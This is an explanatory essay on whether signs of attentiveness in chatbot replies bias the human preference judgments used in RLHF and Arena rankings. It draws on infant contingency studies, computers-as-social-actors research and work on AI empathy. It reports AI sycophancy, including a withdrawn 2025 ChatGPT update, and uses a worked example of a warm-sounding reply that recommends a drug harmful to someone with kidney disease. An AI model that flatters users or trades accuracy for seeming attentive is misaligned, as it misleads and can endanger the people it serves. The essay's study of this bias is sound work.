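# Does perceived responsiveness bias the human judgments used to train and evaluate AI models?

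## What raters compare and what responsiveness means

Developers of AI chatbots train models partly on records of which replies people preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and compare finished models by letting people vote between them. In both cases, a person reads the replies, picks the better one, and seldom has to explain why.

Psychologists who study couples use "perceived responsiveness" to mean the sense that a partner understands, values and cares about you, whether or not the partner does. A chatbot's reply can produce something like it with a kind sentence or a detail from last week's conversation. If raters score such replies higher than the quality of the answer warrants, the scores that developers train on and advertise partly measure how attentive a model seems.

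### From a choice to a score

The basic unit of feedback is the preference label, a record of which of two replies to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some labelling tasks let raters mark how strongly they prefer a reply, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a plain choice before training, which discards the strength of the preference. The preferred reply was only judged better than the other, so both may be wrong.

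Paid professionals produce most of the comparisons behind the popular models, according to Lambert. Ordinary users add more judgments when they choose between two replies in an app or press thumbs up or thumbs down under a single reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added thumbs data to the training of an April 2025 ChatGPT update, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's view or conduct when accuracy or sound judgment calls for disagreement. OpenAI also tests candidate models on a small share of users before launch and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. The same kind of judgment can therefore shape a model and then help decide whether the company releases it.

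Developers now train models on preferences from other AI models as well as from people, but they do not publish the proportions. In mathematics, a program can check which answer is right. Human taste can influence training most where no such check exists, as in personal advice.

The best-known public vote takes place on Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena, became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. By that June, Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) set out the core procedure, and Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, describes the same steps. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes before the site reveals their names. Only votes cast before the names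 appear count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and developers enter unreleased models under codenames to see how they do. Arena shares some of the feedback with developers, according to its *How It Works*, so the ranking also feeds into development.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since May 2026 the text ranking has included votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site turns into a contest partway through. Voters in those chats favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena now corrects for both tendencies. Voters may favour the same company's models because they like a familiar style or because the reply seems to continue the same conversation, but the votes alone don't show which. Since June, a separate ranking of agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) has used behaviour such as file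 downloads and retries as well as votes.

On the text ranking, voters write the prompts themselves. Under this arrangement, called author-coupled labelling, any attention a reply shows is attention to the voter. Paid labelling can assign prompt writing and voting to different people. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with asking whether it should, as a guard against sycophancy. Separating the roles makes long conversations hard to collect, because somebody has to keep the conversation going live.

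### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn millions of choices into scores, Arena and most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a hidden strength, a positive number p. The chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the two strengths added together:

P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

An item of strength 3 thus beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. In AI work people usually write each strength as the exponential of a score r, so that p = e^r, and the formula becomes:

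P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the gap between the scores matters, as Lambert points out; adding ten to every score changes no prediction. A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of 0.25 gives A a 56% chance, and a gap of 1 gives it 73%.

On Arena the items are models, and the fit yields one score for each. In training the items are single replies, and the scores come from a reward model. To build one, a developer takes a language model and adds a small output layer that turns a prompt and a reply into one number. For each labelled pair, training reduces this quantity:

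−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The training loss shrinks as the score of the chosen reply rises above the score of the rejected one. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score replies that no person has read. Each score is a single number that combines everything that influenced the raters, such as a correct dose, a tidy list or a kind word, without separating their effects.

The developer trains the chatbot last, by having it write replies to many prompts, scoring them, and adjusting it so that high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI bases its scores on several things, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight given to each affects the result. Optimisation pressure is how strongly this step pushes a model toward high-scoring replies. Under enough of it, even a slight preference among raters can become a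 strong tendency in the model.

### Measuring the sense of being understood

Rice, Kumashiro and Arriaga (2020), in *Mind the Gap*, give the standard definition of perceived responsiveness as a process by which people come to believe that a partner attends to and reacts supportively to the central features of their self. The feeling has three parts: understanding (the sense that the partner has grasped what you are like and what you need), validation (the sense that the partner respects and accepts it), and caring (the sense that your welfare matters to them).

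Researchers measure perceived responsiveness with questionnaires. In *Perceived Partner Responsiveness Forecasts Behavioral Intimacy as Measured by Affectionate Touch*, Jolink, Chang and Algoe (2021) gave most of their couples 18 items covering all three parts, such as "My partner understands me" and "My partner is responsive to my needs". People rated each item from 1 (not at all true, or never) to 7 (very true, or true all of the time). Their answers were highly consistent across items, with an average reliability of 0.94 across four samples, where 1 is perfect. Shorter versions exist, and Rice and colleagues used three items.

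Rice and colleagues gave those three items to both members of 236 couples and also asked each person how responsive they tried to be. The correlation between one partner's perception and the other's own account was 0.33, which means the two measures share only about a tenth of their variation. Some of the mismatch may arise because people don't rate their own kindness objectively. Still, the questionnaire clearly measures the receiver's impression, which can be strong even when it has little basis. This lets researchers study whether chatbot users feel understood without first settling whether a language model understands anything.

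A questionnaire about a spouse is a poor fit for a rater, though, because the rater may have read only one reply. Feeling heard, as Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023) describe it in *Feeling heard*, is a closer fit because it arises from one particular conversation, whereas perceived responsiveness is a general judgment of a partner. They divide feeling heard into five components: having a voice, receiving attention, empathy and respect, and sharing common ground. After two surveys, of 194 people in the Netherlands and 1,000 in the United States, they settled on an eight-item scale and found that the components form a single feeling.

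Arena voters say only which reply was better, not whether they felt understood. To connect the two, researchers have to ask about that feeling separately, or change the reply and see whether the votes change.

### What a reply can carry

A text reply has no face and no tone of voice. Its responsiveness cues, the features that suggest attention to the user, have to lie in the words and in when they arrive:

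- uptake of the user's words, by repeating a phrase, paraphrasing or summing up (therapists learn to paraphrase and summarise as part of active listening, as Roos and colleagues note)
- a question or remark that makes sense only after this particular message, which is a visible mark of contingency, the dependence of one party's behaviour on what the other has just done
- warmth, such as sympathy or encouragement
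- a remembered detail from earlier in the chat or from a previous one
- timing

Slow and fast replies can both leave a bad impression. According to research that Roos and colleagues cite, people may interpret a lack of instant feedback online as a lack of interest. But Lambert observes that, for models that reason at length before answering, a very fast reply can make the model seem less intelligent.

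Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father has kidney disease. Weeks later, she asks which painkiller he can take for a sore back. The chatbot could reply in three ways.

| Reply | What it contains | Medically sound | Uses the remembered fact | Displays memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Advises against ibuprofen because of his kidney disease and suggests paracetamol | Yes | Yes | Yes, in passing |
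| B | Opens by remembering how worried she is about him, then recommends ibuprofen | No | No | Yes |
| C | Gives paracetamol as the usual choice for most adults and warns that people with kidney disease should avoid ibuprofen | Yes | No | No |

Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug. These drugs can reduce blood flow through the kidneys and so harm kidneys that already work poorly. Doctors generally tell people with kidney disease to avoid ibuprofen without medical approval, and paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is the usual first choice.

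A chatbot uses memory when a remembered fact changes the substance of its answer, and displays memory when it mentions something it remembers. Reply B only displays memory, because its advice would be the same, and just as dangerous, without the first sentence. Reply A does both, but it could have used the fact without mentioning it, by recommending paracetamol and ruling out ibuprofen with no explanation. A rater who looks for signs of attention might then give the chatbot no credit for the memory that protected her father.

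### When a preference counts as bias

Suppose the user picks B over A. She may have liked B's opening sentence, or she may not know how ibuprofen affects the kidneys, which is presumably why she asked. We can't tell the reason from her vote. A vote for A over C would not show bias either, because A helps her more by applying the warning to her father's case, a step C leaves to her.

Here, a cue biases judgment if it raises a reply's chance of being preferred while accuracy, relevance and usefulness stay the same. A clean test is to have raters compare C with a copy that adds one sentence about how worried she must be. If they choose the copy more than half the time, the sentence has made the reply more likely to be preferred without improving the advice. In a Bradley–Terry model, a reply's score can be written as r = q + γc, where q is the quality of the answer, c is 1 if the cue is present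 and 0 if it is absent, and γ is the amount the cue adds, which is greater than zero if the cue biases judgment.

Ratings can be biased in this sense even when the better answer wins. If A's quality exceeds B's by 1 and B's kind opening adds 0.4 to its score (both figures are invented), B's chance of winning rises from 27% to 35%. Most raters still choose A's safe advice, but the labels now partly reflect B's kind opening.

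Agreement, length and confidence often come with attentiveness and need separate treatment. An attentive reply can still contradict the user, as A would if she had proposed ibuprofen herself. The added sentence makes the copy of C longer, so a careful experimenter would add a neutral sentence to the plain version to match. B recommends a drug confidently while C hedges with a warning, and some raters may prefer a firm answer.

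When they can't run an experiment, analysts try to separate such features statistically. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group then running Chatbot Arena, added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry fit, much like the γc above, and found that length carried by far the most weight. Arena later did the same for tone, using an AI model to sort replies into five grades from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Raters may have been rewarding warmth, but a cheerful tone is not the same as attention to the user, and nobody had matched the cheerful and neutral replies for accuracy. Arena itself warns that positive tone and answer quality may go together. The result is a reason to run the experiment with the added sentence, but it can't replace that experiment.

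The word "usefulness" in the definition is open to dispute. If a frightened daughter needs reassurance as well as the name of a drug, the copy of C with the kind sentence is more useful to her, and preferring it is sound judgment. On one view, signs of attention suggest a mind that cares, and raters reward that impression however useful the answer is. Others regard attentiveness as part of a good answer, so raters who reward it are judging well. Raters may also respond mostly to other features, chiefly information, length and agreement, with responsiveness cues adding little once those are equal.

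## The case that people reward signs of attention because they suggest a mind

Most people who rate chatbot replies know that a program wrote them, but a reply that seems attentive may still give them the impression of a mind behind the text and make them think better of the answer. Research on infants and machines suggests this explanation. Babies treat things that respond to them as social partners, and adults seem to keep some of this habit.

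Butko and Movellan (2010), in *Detecting contingencies*, describe a phone call in which a man named Peter says hello and hears a reply in Basque, a language he doesn't know. He speaks again and the voice answers again. Peter understands none of it, but he is sure that a person is on the line and not a recording, because the replies are contingent on his speech.

### Babies and things that respond

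Butko and Movellan recount a 1972 experiment in which the psychologist John Watson put mobiles above the cribs of two-month-old babies. For one group, the mobile turned when the baby moved its head. For the other, it turned on a pre-recorded schedule. After four daily ten-minute sessions, the babies in the first group had learned to control the mobile, and they smiled and cooed at it.

In the Society for Research in Child Development's *Oral History Interview* (2004), Watson proposed that a baby takes an object to be social simply because it responds to the baby, and smiles and coos for that reason. He also thought the degree of this responsiveness, or contingency, matters. A baby sees its leg move every time it kicks, while a parent responds often but not always. He thought babies first look for perfect contingencies, which teach them about their own bodies, and at around three months turn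 to high but imperfect ones, which teach them about other people. He described his contribution as largely theoretical.

A baby may smile at the mobile simply because making something happen is fun. Researchers have used the same method for more than 50 years to study how babies learn and remember the effects of their own movements, according to *Making the World Behave* (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021). Later experimenters therefore studied gaze following, the tendency to look where somebody else is looking, which is more closely tied to other minds.

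*The Development of Gaze Following as a Bayesian Systems Identification Problem* (Movellan and Watson, 2002) describes an experiment in which 28 infants, about ten months old, each spent three minutes with a robot whose head was a patterned box. For half of the infants, the robot made sounds in response to theirs. The others got a replay of a session with a different infant, so they saw and heard the same activity without having caused it. Infants with the responsive robot vocalised five times as much as the others, and when it turned its head, they looked the same way.

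*Whose gaze will infants follow?* (Johnson, Slaughter and Carey, 1998) separated the effect of responding from the effect of having a face. The experimenters sat 12-month-olds in front of a furry brown object the size of a dog, which had either eyes, ears and a nose or no face. The object either beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed a light when the infant moved, or beeped and flashed just as much on a schedule taken from another infant's session. These combinations made four groups, and a fifth group faced an adult stranger who responded. After a minute the object or person turned 45 degrees to one side, and the experimenters counted the infant's looks to that side minus looks to the other.

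| What the infant faced | Average score |
|---|---|
| Adult stranger, responsive | 1.62 |
| Object with a face, responsive | 1.54 |
| Object without a face, responsive | 1.35 |
| Object with a face, unresponsive | 1.18 |
| Object without a face, unresponsive | −0.46 |

Only the last score is indistinguishable from chance. Infants followed a faceless object that responded to them about as readily as they followed a person. They also followed an object that had a face but didn't respond, and they were not clearly more likely to follow an object with both features than one with either alone.

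A person operated Johnson's object, so unconscious coaching was possible. *Automated Gaze-Contingent Objects Elicit Orientation Following in 8-Month-Old Infants* (Deligianni, Senju and colleagues, 2011) avoided this by using a computer. An eye tracker followed the gaze of 18 infants, and whenever an infant looked at a shape in the middle of the screen, the shape moved and made a noise. Another 18 infants watched replays. The shape then turned toward one of two objects in the lower corners. In the responsive group, 15 infants looked first at that object more often than at the other, and one did the reverse. In the replay group, 10 infants favored the object the shape had turned to and 7 favored the other. Both groups spent about half their time looking at the central shape, so the replay had not bored the infants. Deligianni and colleagues suggest that contingency can create an "illusion of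 being addressed".

Butko and Movellan put the baby's task in mathematical terms. A baby hears its own voice, background noise and sometimes an answer, and answers tend to come within a short window after the baby makes a sound. If sounds are no more common in that window than at other times, nobody is answering. In a simplified case, suppose background noise fills the window 10% of the time, and a responsive adult fills it 70% of the time (both figures are invented). Each sound in the window then makes a responsive adult seven times likelier relative to an empty room. A baby that starts at even odds and hears a sound after each of three coos reaches odds of 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 to 1, or 99.7%. Uncertainty, measured as entropy, is

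H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability that somebody is responding. It falls from 1 bit to about 0.03. Three answers nearly settle the matter. Some infants in the robot experiment behaved as if they were collecting this kind of evidence, by making a sound and then waiting silently for five to seven seconds.

The evidence so far concerns the timing of responses, but *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors* (Tauzin and Gergely, 2021) varied their content. Ten-month-old infants watched two shapes take turns making sequences of three sounds. The second shape either repeated the first shape's sequence exactly, made random sounds, or kept part of the sequence and changed the rest, so that A-B-C might be followed by A-D-E. One shape then turned toward an object. Infants looked more at that object than at the alternative only after the partly changed replies, not after exact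 copies or random sounds. Human conversation also falls between exact repetition and randomness, since a good reply depends on what came before but isn't fully predictable from it.

### Taking part and watching

Many raters talk with the model themselves, but some read someone else's conversation with it. Infants seem to judge an interaction they take part in differently from one they watch. In *Contingency Is Not Enough*, Beier and Carey (2013) had 175 infants aged 12 to 13 months watch an experimenter interact with a furry object that beeped and blinked. When the object responded, it always followed the same pattern, and the researchers varied only the experimenter's behavior. He talked to the object and smiled, clapped at it and smiled, or knocked two sticks together with a blank expression. In a baseline version, he sat silent while it beeped.

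Infants followed the object's later turn after the conversation and, less reliably, after the hand clapping. They did not follow it after the stick clapping, even in a version where the experimenter stared at the object throughout.

Beier and Carey repeated most of this with 89 adults and a bright green object, and asked them to describe in writing what the object had done. After the conversation, 11 of 19 used mental terms such as "looking" or "wanting", compared with 2 of 17 after the stick clapping and 6 of 20 when the experimenter chatted to an object that never answered. His friendly manner therefore could not fully explain the result either. The adults seem to have needed both a response and an exchange that looked social to use such terms.

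Infants who take part in an exchange need fewer social cues than infants who only watch one. In earlier experiments, infants followed the direction in which an object turned after it had responded to their leg kicks or glances, even though these exchanges did not resemble conversation. Beier and Carey conclude that separate mechanisms handle taking part and watching, but they compared their results with other researchers' experiments instead of testing both groups in one study. Tauzin and Gergely's result also complicates this conclusion, because their infants only watched and had no smiling person to show them that the exchange was social. Perhaps a reply that partly differs from the signal it answers looks social enough without one.

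If adults resemble infants here, a voter on Arena could feel addressed by almost any response, because the voter wrote the prompt. A labeller who reads someone else's chat would need to see something that looks like a social exchange, but a chat in ordinary language easily looks like one. The difference between taking part and watching may therefore matter less for chatbots than for furry objects.

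### Why adults treat machines as people

Adults know what a computer is, and a theory of why they would treat one socially has to allow for that. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo gave the most widely used account of anthropomorphism in *On Seeing Human* (2007). They named three factors:

- **Knowledge of people.** Everyone knows from the inside what being human is like, so this knowledge comes to mind first when they try to make sense of something else. The more the thing resembles a person, the more readily it comes. People can correct the first impression, but that takes effort and a reason to bother.
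- **The wish to predict and control.** Treating a thing as if it had intentions is a handy way to guess what it will do next, so people do it more when a thing behaves unpredictably and they need to deal with it.
- **The wish for company.** People who lack human contact are more inclined to find it elsewhere.

A chatbot rates high on all three because it uses human language, it is hard to predict, and many people talk to it when they are alone. The theory also implies that raters will differ. A lonely user has more reason to see a companion in the replies than a contractor working late in a shift, but a tired contractor may also make less effort to correct a first impression.

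In *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), Clifford Nass and his Stanford colleagues Steuer and Tauber reported experiments in which people treated desktop computers with the manners they use with other people. In the best-known experiment, on politeness, a computer tutored participants, who then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favorably than those who used a different one, much as people soften criticism when they give it face to face. Nass, Moon and Carney found the same pattern in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999). This work is closer to preference labeling than the infant studies are, because participants rated a machine's performance, and their ratings differed although the performance did not.

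The participants denied thinking of computers as people or believing that computers deserved courtesy. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism was therefore the wrong word. They proposed that people apply social rules out of habit when a machine has enough of the usual triggers, such as words and turn-taking, without ever forming a belief about its mind. If so, signs of attention could raise ratings without suggesting a mind.

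The politeness result may also be out of date. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original experiment for her 2023 paper, *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers*, and found no such effect. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) Heyselaar suggests that people may treat machines socially only while the technology is new to them. If so, the effect could still hold for chatbots, which are newer than desktops, but it might fade as people get used to them.

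### Experiments that change the attention

The closest adult counterpart to the infant replays comes from Jonathan Gratch's group at the University of Southern California, which built animated listeners called rapport agents. As a person tells a story, the on-screen listener nods and shifts its posture in response to the speaker's voice and movements. *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (2007) compared this listener with one that made movements recorded for a different speaker. Speakers felt more rapport with the listener that responded to them. Both listeners nodded, so the amount of friendly feedback could not explain the difference.

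S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, applies the idea to text. He calls a message contingent when it builds on the earlier messages in an exchange, not only the latest one. *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human-Computer Interaction* (2016), by Sundar, Bellur, Oh and colleagues, tested whether a live chat or a display of the user's earlier actions made a film-search website feel more contingent. The display did, and it also made the site feel more like a dialogue, but the chat made little difference. In *Humanizing Chatbots* (2019), Go and Sundar found that replies that took up the user's earlier messages could make up for the lack of a humanlike picture. A chatbot does something similar when it mentions a detail from earlier in the conversation. The studies measured users' impressions and engagement, however, and did not vary the correctness of the advice.

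In *What Robots Can Teach Us About Intimacy* (2016), Birnbaum, Mizrahi, Hoffman and colleagues asked people to tell a small desktop robot about a personal event. The robot replied through gestures and written text, either responsively or unresponsively. People leaned toward the responsive robot and smiled at it more, and were more willing to have it with them in a stressful situation. But its replies were kinder as well as more attentive, so the experiment can't show which quality people liked. People were also judging the robot as company, and kindness may be just what they needed from it.

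A cue can take much less effort than a sympathetic reply. Huh (2025), in *The impact of emojis on perceived responsiveness and relationship satisfaction*, showed 260 American adults 15 short text conversations and asked them to imagine that a close friend had sent the replies. Each reply randomly appeared with or without emojis. Participants then rated how responsive and likable the friend was, how close they felt to the friend, and how satisfied they would be with the friendship.

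The last column below uses the averages to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen rating of an emoji reply is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a plain one, assuming ratings follow a bell curve. This is closer to a preference label than the averages are.

| Rating | Scale | Text only | With emojis | Chance that the emoji reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 1–5 | 3.57 | 4.43 | 77% |
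| Likability | 1–7 | 5.55 | 5.65 | 53% |
| Closeness | 1–7 | 4.83 | 5.06 | 55% |
| Satisfaction | 1–5 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 52% |

Emojis made the friend seem far more responsive but hardly more likable. In the Bradley–Terry model, the 53% chance for likability corresponds to a γ (the amount a cue adds to a reply's score) of only about 0.12. For responsiveness, γ would be about 1.2. A person can evidently notice a sign of attention without liking the sender much more for it.

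Huh's exact figures are uncertain for several reasons. Huh measured responsiveness with a single question, which some participants may have read as asking how lively the reply was. Object emojis raised the score about as much as face emojis did (4.45 and 4.42), which fits that reading better than the idea that people saw an emotion in the reply. The plain and emoji replies also didn't always have the same wording. In Huh's own example, the plain reply repeats the news of a promotion before congratulating the friend, and the emoji version doesn't. Huh's statistical model also gives emojis a total effect of 0.47 on likability, which is hard to reconcile with averages only 0.10 apart. The averages are safer to rely on, but they describe texts from an imagined friend, whom participants would already assume to have a mind.

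### From these findings to raters

To get from babies, robots and emojis to biased preference labels, the argument has to go through four steps:

1. People notice when something responds to them and treat it as an agent, meaning something that perceives and acts with a purpose.
2. They do this with software, even though they know it is software.
3. A reply with more responsiveness cues gives a stronger impression of a mind than a reply with fewer.
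4. That impression makes people prefer the reply by more than its accuracy and usefulness warrant.

It is well established that infants of eight to twelve months treat responsive things as agents. Four laboratories found much the same result with objects ranging from patterned boxes to computer graphics, and replays of the objects' behavior ruled out the amount of activity as the cause. Perceived responsiveness, however, involves more than seeing something as an agent. An infant who looks where a furry lump is pointing may credit it with attention, or with something to communicate, but nothing suggests that the infant feels understood by it, let alone cared for.

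Findings from infants also may not apply to adults. The Cornell psychologist Michael Goldstein, whose laboratory tested babies with a responsive car, proposes that infants may begin with only "a contingency detector" and learn about people from there. Medical Xpress' *Timely responses—even from a car* (2024) also reports that he thinks the experiment probably wouldn't work with two-year-olds. If toddlers already know too much about cars to be fooled by one, adults might know too much about chatbots to be fooled by them.

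However, 11 of Beier and Carey's 19 adults described a painted box in mental terms after watching it beep at a man, even though they knew what it was. Either an automatic process from infancy still influenced their choice of words, or they were playing along with the experimenter. Beier and Carey think the second explanation requires rather convoluted reasoning, since few adults played along when the object stayed silent, but they leave the question open. Knowing that a thing is a machine doesn't stop people from talking about it as if it had a mind. But people also say that a printer hates them, so talking this way is weak evidence that they believe the machine has a mind.

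The third step is the weakest. Most of the infant experiments, and Gratch's too, compared something that responded with something that did not, whereas raters compare two replies that both respond. On Arena, both replies answer the same prompt and appear only after the voter sends it. In Butko and Movellan's terms, a chatbot answers every time you write and never when you don't, so one exchange removes nearly all doubt about whether something is responding, and a second sign of attention can remove little more. Johnson and colleagues' scores are consistent with this, because infants did not follow the object more when they had two good reasons to than when they had one. If adults detect agency in the same way, a chatbot's first fluent sentence is enough to make it seem like an agent, and a warm sentence after it does not strengthen that impression.

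A defender can reply that answers vary in how much their content depends on the user's message, even when their timing depends on it equally. An answer about painkillers can include some sentences that would suit anyone who asked and others that would make sense only to the woman whose father has kidney disease. Infants in Tauzin and Gergely's study told replies apart by content alone, and Sundar's experiments suggest that adults also notice such differences. Huh's participants saw large differences in responsiveness between replies to the same message. So raters can probably tell which of two replies is more attentive, even if neither seems more likely to come from a mind.

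But this kind of contingency is hard to separate from quality, because advice fitted to the father's illness is also better advice. The bias would have to come from cues that make a reply seem contingent on the user's message without improving its substance, such as an opening line that repeats the user's words before stock advice. None of these experiments isolates the effect of such cues.

These studies also don't test whether an impression of a mind makes an answer seem better. They measured gaze following, rapport with a listener that gave no answers, and wanting a robot's company, which people might do even if they thought its answers were poor. The emoji result gives some reason to expect a small effect. The infant work hints at a larger one, because a baby who follows a responsive object seems to expect it to point out something worth seeing. If adults likewise expected more from a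 source that seemed to be addressing them, attentiveness would raise their trust in an answer as well as their liking for whoever gave it. Researchers could test this guess by asking raters to judge the accuracy of matched answers with and without an attentive opening.

Even a clear preference for the attentive version wouldn't prove that people prefer it because it suggests a mind. They might simply enjoy kind words. B. J. Fogg and Nass tried to separate the two possibilities in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), where participants played a guessing game with a computer that praised their contributions. Some believed the praise reflected how well they had done. Others had been told that it had nothing to do with their performance, so for them it could not be a sign that the computer had paid attention. The two groups responded alike, and both felt better and thought more highly of the computer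 than people who got neutral feedback.

With only 41 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between conditions. Still, praise worked on people who had every reason to discount it. If their liking had depended on the impression of an attentive mind, knowing they had reason to discount the praise should have weakened it. Flattering or friendly replies could therefore bias ratings even if no rater imagines a mind behind them, and reminding raters that they are talking to a program might not help much.

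## The case that attentiveness is part of a good answer

Participants in Fogg and Nass's study thought more highly of a computer when it praised them, even though they knew the praise was empty. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on how much they valued the praise. One can defend raters who reward attentiveness on three grounds: attentive answers are often more correct, feeling heard is good for people regardless of the advice they get, and developers collect preferences to learn what people want.

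### Answers that fit the person

In the painkiller example, Reply A gives better medical advice than Reply C because it takes the father's case into account. Similarly, a doctor who never read the patient's notes would give worse advice as well as seem colder.

Medical professionals also tend to pick replies that seem empathetic. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an earlier study that compared doctors' answers on a Reddit forum with AI answers to the same questions. Medical professionals who didn't know which answers came from AI preferred the AI answer in 79% of 585 cases, and they judged the AI answers better and more empathetic. But the AI answers were also longer, so empathy may have had little effect on their choice.

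People count a useful answer as part of being heard. Roos and colleagues asked their Dutch participants to recall an online conversation and explain why they had or hadn't felt heard in it. Among those who had felt heard, 46% mentioned active engagement, such as follow-up questions, summaries or remembering what they had said, and 49% mentioned effort, which included solving the problem or giving a good answer. One participant who hadn't felt heard complained of "some sort of standard answer". The eight-item scale developed from this research has no item about effort, so studies that use it may miss the part of feeling heard that is most closely related to answer quality.

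Users of ChatGPT make similar complaints. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 270 adults in April 2024 who had used it repeatedly for emotional support. 37% found it very helpful, 36% helpful and 26% a little helpful, and only one person found it no help. The sample excluded people who had given up after trying it once or twice, which inflates these ratings. Satisfied users praised both the information and the sense of being cared for. Many of the dissatisfied said the replies were too general for their situation, a complaint about the advice as much as the attention.

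However, users can more easily notice when a chatbot mentions something it remembers than when it uses that information, so the daughter may give Reply B's opening the credit that Reply A's advice deserves. She may even take the opening as a sign that the chatbot has checked the drug against her father's illness. Feeling attended to can also be a poor guide to whether advice fits. One man in Luo's survey called ChatGPT unhelpful because it "only told me to visit a doctor", but seeing a doctor was surely the right advice for some of the problems people brought to it.

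Mentioning a remembered fact can still be useful when it explains the advice. If the chatbot writes that it is avoiding ibuprofen because of her father's kidney disease, the daughter can correct it if it has confused him with her uncle. The argument from accuracy therefore supports using remembered facts that change the advice, and mentioning them when that lets the user check them. It does not justify B's opening, which would have to be valuable in itself.

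### What feeling heard is worth

Roos and colleagues review research on couples that links perceived responsiveness to more satisfying relationships, greater well-being and higher self-esteem. They also draw on studies of fairness in courts and workplaces, where people value the chance to state their case even if it doesn't change the decision. That is a fair parallel to a chatbot that acknowledges a worry and then gives the advice it would have given anyway.

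There is experimental evidence for chatbots too. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,381 people to spend 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4. One was a companion called Jessie, instructed to be caring and friendly. The second was a general assistant that gave no emotional responses, and the third could only convert units, do basic arithmetic and help with grammar. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after the session. Afterwards, they also rated how heard they felt and how well the chatbot had performed.

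| Chatbot | Felt heard | Performance | Fall in loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 70.6 | 82.3 | 8.7 |
| General assistant | 24.9 | 68.9 | 2.1 |
| Limited assistant | 11.5 | 51.2 | −0.5 |

De Freitas and colleagues then estimated how much of the companion's advantage came from feeling heard and how much from performance. They report that feeling heard mattered a little over twice as much as performance in the comparison with the general assistant. But they seem to have swapped two figures, because they report that performance explained less of the companion's advantage over the limited assistant, where the performance gap was much wider. If so, feeling heard mattered about five times as much as performance in the comparison with the general assistant.

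Participants reported feeling heard and feeling less lonely at the same moment, so the relief could have produced the sense of being heard. The assistants' messages also carried a notice that an AI system had generated them, which the companion's apparently lacked. The performance ratings also complicate the case, because the same underlying model scored 13 points higher when it was friendly, on items such as whether it kept track of context. The stiff assistant may really have been worse at conversation, but people who feel heard may also overrate the competence of whatever they are talking to. In that case, their ratings would be biased even though the comfort was real.

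The comfort also seems to be short-lived. In a week-long experiment by the same group, loneliness fell after each day's chat, but it also gradually declined among people who only filled in the daily questionnaire. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the reductions as "momentary". In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or keeping a short journal. Only the students who texted a person ended up less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than a one-sentence daily journal entry, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Yet students generally felt good while chatting with either the chatbot or a fellow student, as Freeland Fisher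 notes in *The human advantage we’re not leveraging*.

Relief is valuable even if it lasts only a few hours, and a rater is judging a single reply, which nobody expects to cure loneliness. So a frightened daughter can reasonably prefer the copy of C with a kind sentence added. But her preference is very weak evidence of whether a model that talks to her like that every day will do her good.

### When people know the reply came from an AI

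Experiments comparing AI with human replies mostly find that AI makes people feel more heard, but that knowing a reply came from AI removes some of that benefit. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separately varied who wrote a message and who the recipient was told wrote it. The AI's messages made people feel more heard than those of untrained human writers, but labeling a message as AI-written made them feel less heard. The two effects were about the same size and roughly cancelled out, as Wakslak explained in a USC release (2024). People who felt positive about AI minded the label less.

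Outside raters who judged the same messages found that the AI had offered more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions, which suits someone who wants to be listened to but would not suit someone asking which painkiller to buy.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) came closer to preference labelling by asking people which of two replies better addressed a personal story, one from ChatGPT or one from a trained crisis-line volunteer. Participants chose ChatGPT's reply 74% of the time when they didn't know who wrote the replies and 62% when they did. In Bradley–Terry terms, the AI's lead fell from about 1.05 to 0.49. In another experiment, where participants were told who wrote every reply, they still found the AI's replies more understanding, more validating and, by the widest margin, more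 caring. However, the measure of validation included agreeing with the person, so a sycophantic reply could have scored well on it.

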